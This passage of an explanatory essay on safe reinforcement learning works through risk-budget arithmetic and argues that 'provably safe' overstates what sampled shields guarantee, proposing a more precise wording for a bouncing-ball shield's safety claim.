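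In Cano Córdoba's process, staying with a budget q uses up 0.01 for the possible violation and leaves (q − 0.01)/0.99 for the return to the start state. Starting from 5 per cent, the budget falls to 4.04 per cent after one stay, then to 3.07, 2.09, 1.10 and 0.104 per cent. Leaving requires 0.1 per cent, so an agent that does not randomise can stay five times and then has to leave. Its total risk is 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.999, just under 5 per cent.

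The researchers tested the method in six environments, including a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000 safety-relevant states, and the agent kept to its limit throughout training. Their theorem requires knowing the safety dynamics, meaning every transition probability that affects safety. They call this a strong assumption.

If the engineers use samples instead, the budget can fail undetected. Suppose they simulate staying 100 times. With probability 0.37, they see no violation, and a model built only from these samples assigns staying zero risk. The agent's budget then never shrinks, so it may stay for ever. The theorem still holds, so the risk in the model is at most 5 per cent, but in the real process an agent that stays for ever fails with probability one.

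### Is "provably" the wrong word?

The word "provably" is defensible here because a guarantee with an ε and a δ is still a theorem, and learning theorists regularly use the word for results that hold with high probability. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) is a clear example. In its setting, every state has a cost, and a violation is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold. The agent starts with empty successor lists and treats every action as safe until it learns otherwise, so it will probably enter unsafe states while learning.

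The theorem bounds the sum of all violations over T steps. With confidence 1−δ, this sum grows at most in proportion to √(ST), where S is the number of states, apart from logarithmic factors and a term that does not depend on T. Going from 10,000 steps to a million multiplies the growing part of the bound by about ten, while its average per step falls to about a tenth. "Provably safe" here means that the agent provably learns to violate the threshold less over time. The paper also proves that no algorithm can do much better in general, and says that zero violation is impossible for an agent that knows nothing at the start.

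Defenders can also point out that every safety proof is about a model. Even the JuliaReach shield is safe only if the equations of the bouncing ball describe the real ball. If proofs that depend on such a condition didn't count, no physical system could be called provably safe.

The objection to calling sampled shields "provably safe" is that readers will take the phrase to mean something stronger. Heck and colleagues describe the aim of classical shielding as ensuring that "nothing bad ever happens", so a reader who knows that literature has good reason to think that a provably safe shield makes violations impossible, at least in its model. A shield built from a complete abstraction does this, but a sampled shield may let the agent fail even in the simulator that produced the samples.

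We think the objection is stronger because the two theorems bound different things. The 2023 theorem on step-wise constraints bounds violations, so it justifies the phrase "provably safe", if only in a weak sense. A sampling certificate bounds only missed successors. Concluding from this that the agent is safe requires further assumptions about the run, which engineers usually do not prove.

The word "provably" is therefore accurate for the bound but misleading for the shield. Engineers can instead say that their model has a proven bound on missed successors, or that their shield is safe in every run of a complete model.

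### A wording that states the guarantee

Suppose engineers build a bouncing-ball shield from random samples, with δ = 0.01 for the whole grid and ε = 0.0001 for every cell and action. The certificate alone supports a claim about one step: with 99 per cent confidence over the samples, for every cell and action, one simulated step from a uniformly random state in the cell leads to a missed successor with probability at most 0.0001.

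A claim about whole runs also has to name the starting states and the horizon, and it needs a condition that connects the run to the sampling distribution. If the engineers have identified the safe cells correctly and the starting states lie in the winning region, they can write:

> In our simulator, a shielded ball that starts at rest at a random height between 7 and 10 metres becomes unsafe within 1,200 steps with probability at most 12 per cent. This limit holds with 99 per cent confidence over the samples (δ = 0.01), provided that the risk of meeting a missed successor at each step stays within the bound certified for uniformly random states of each cell (ε = 0.0001).
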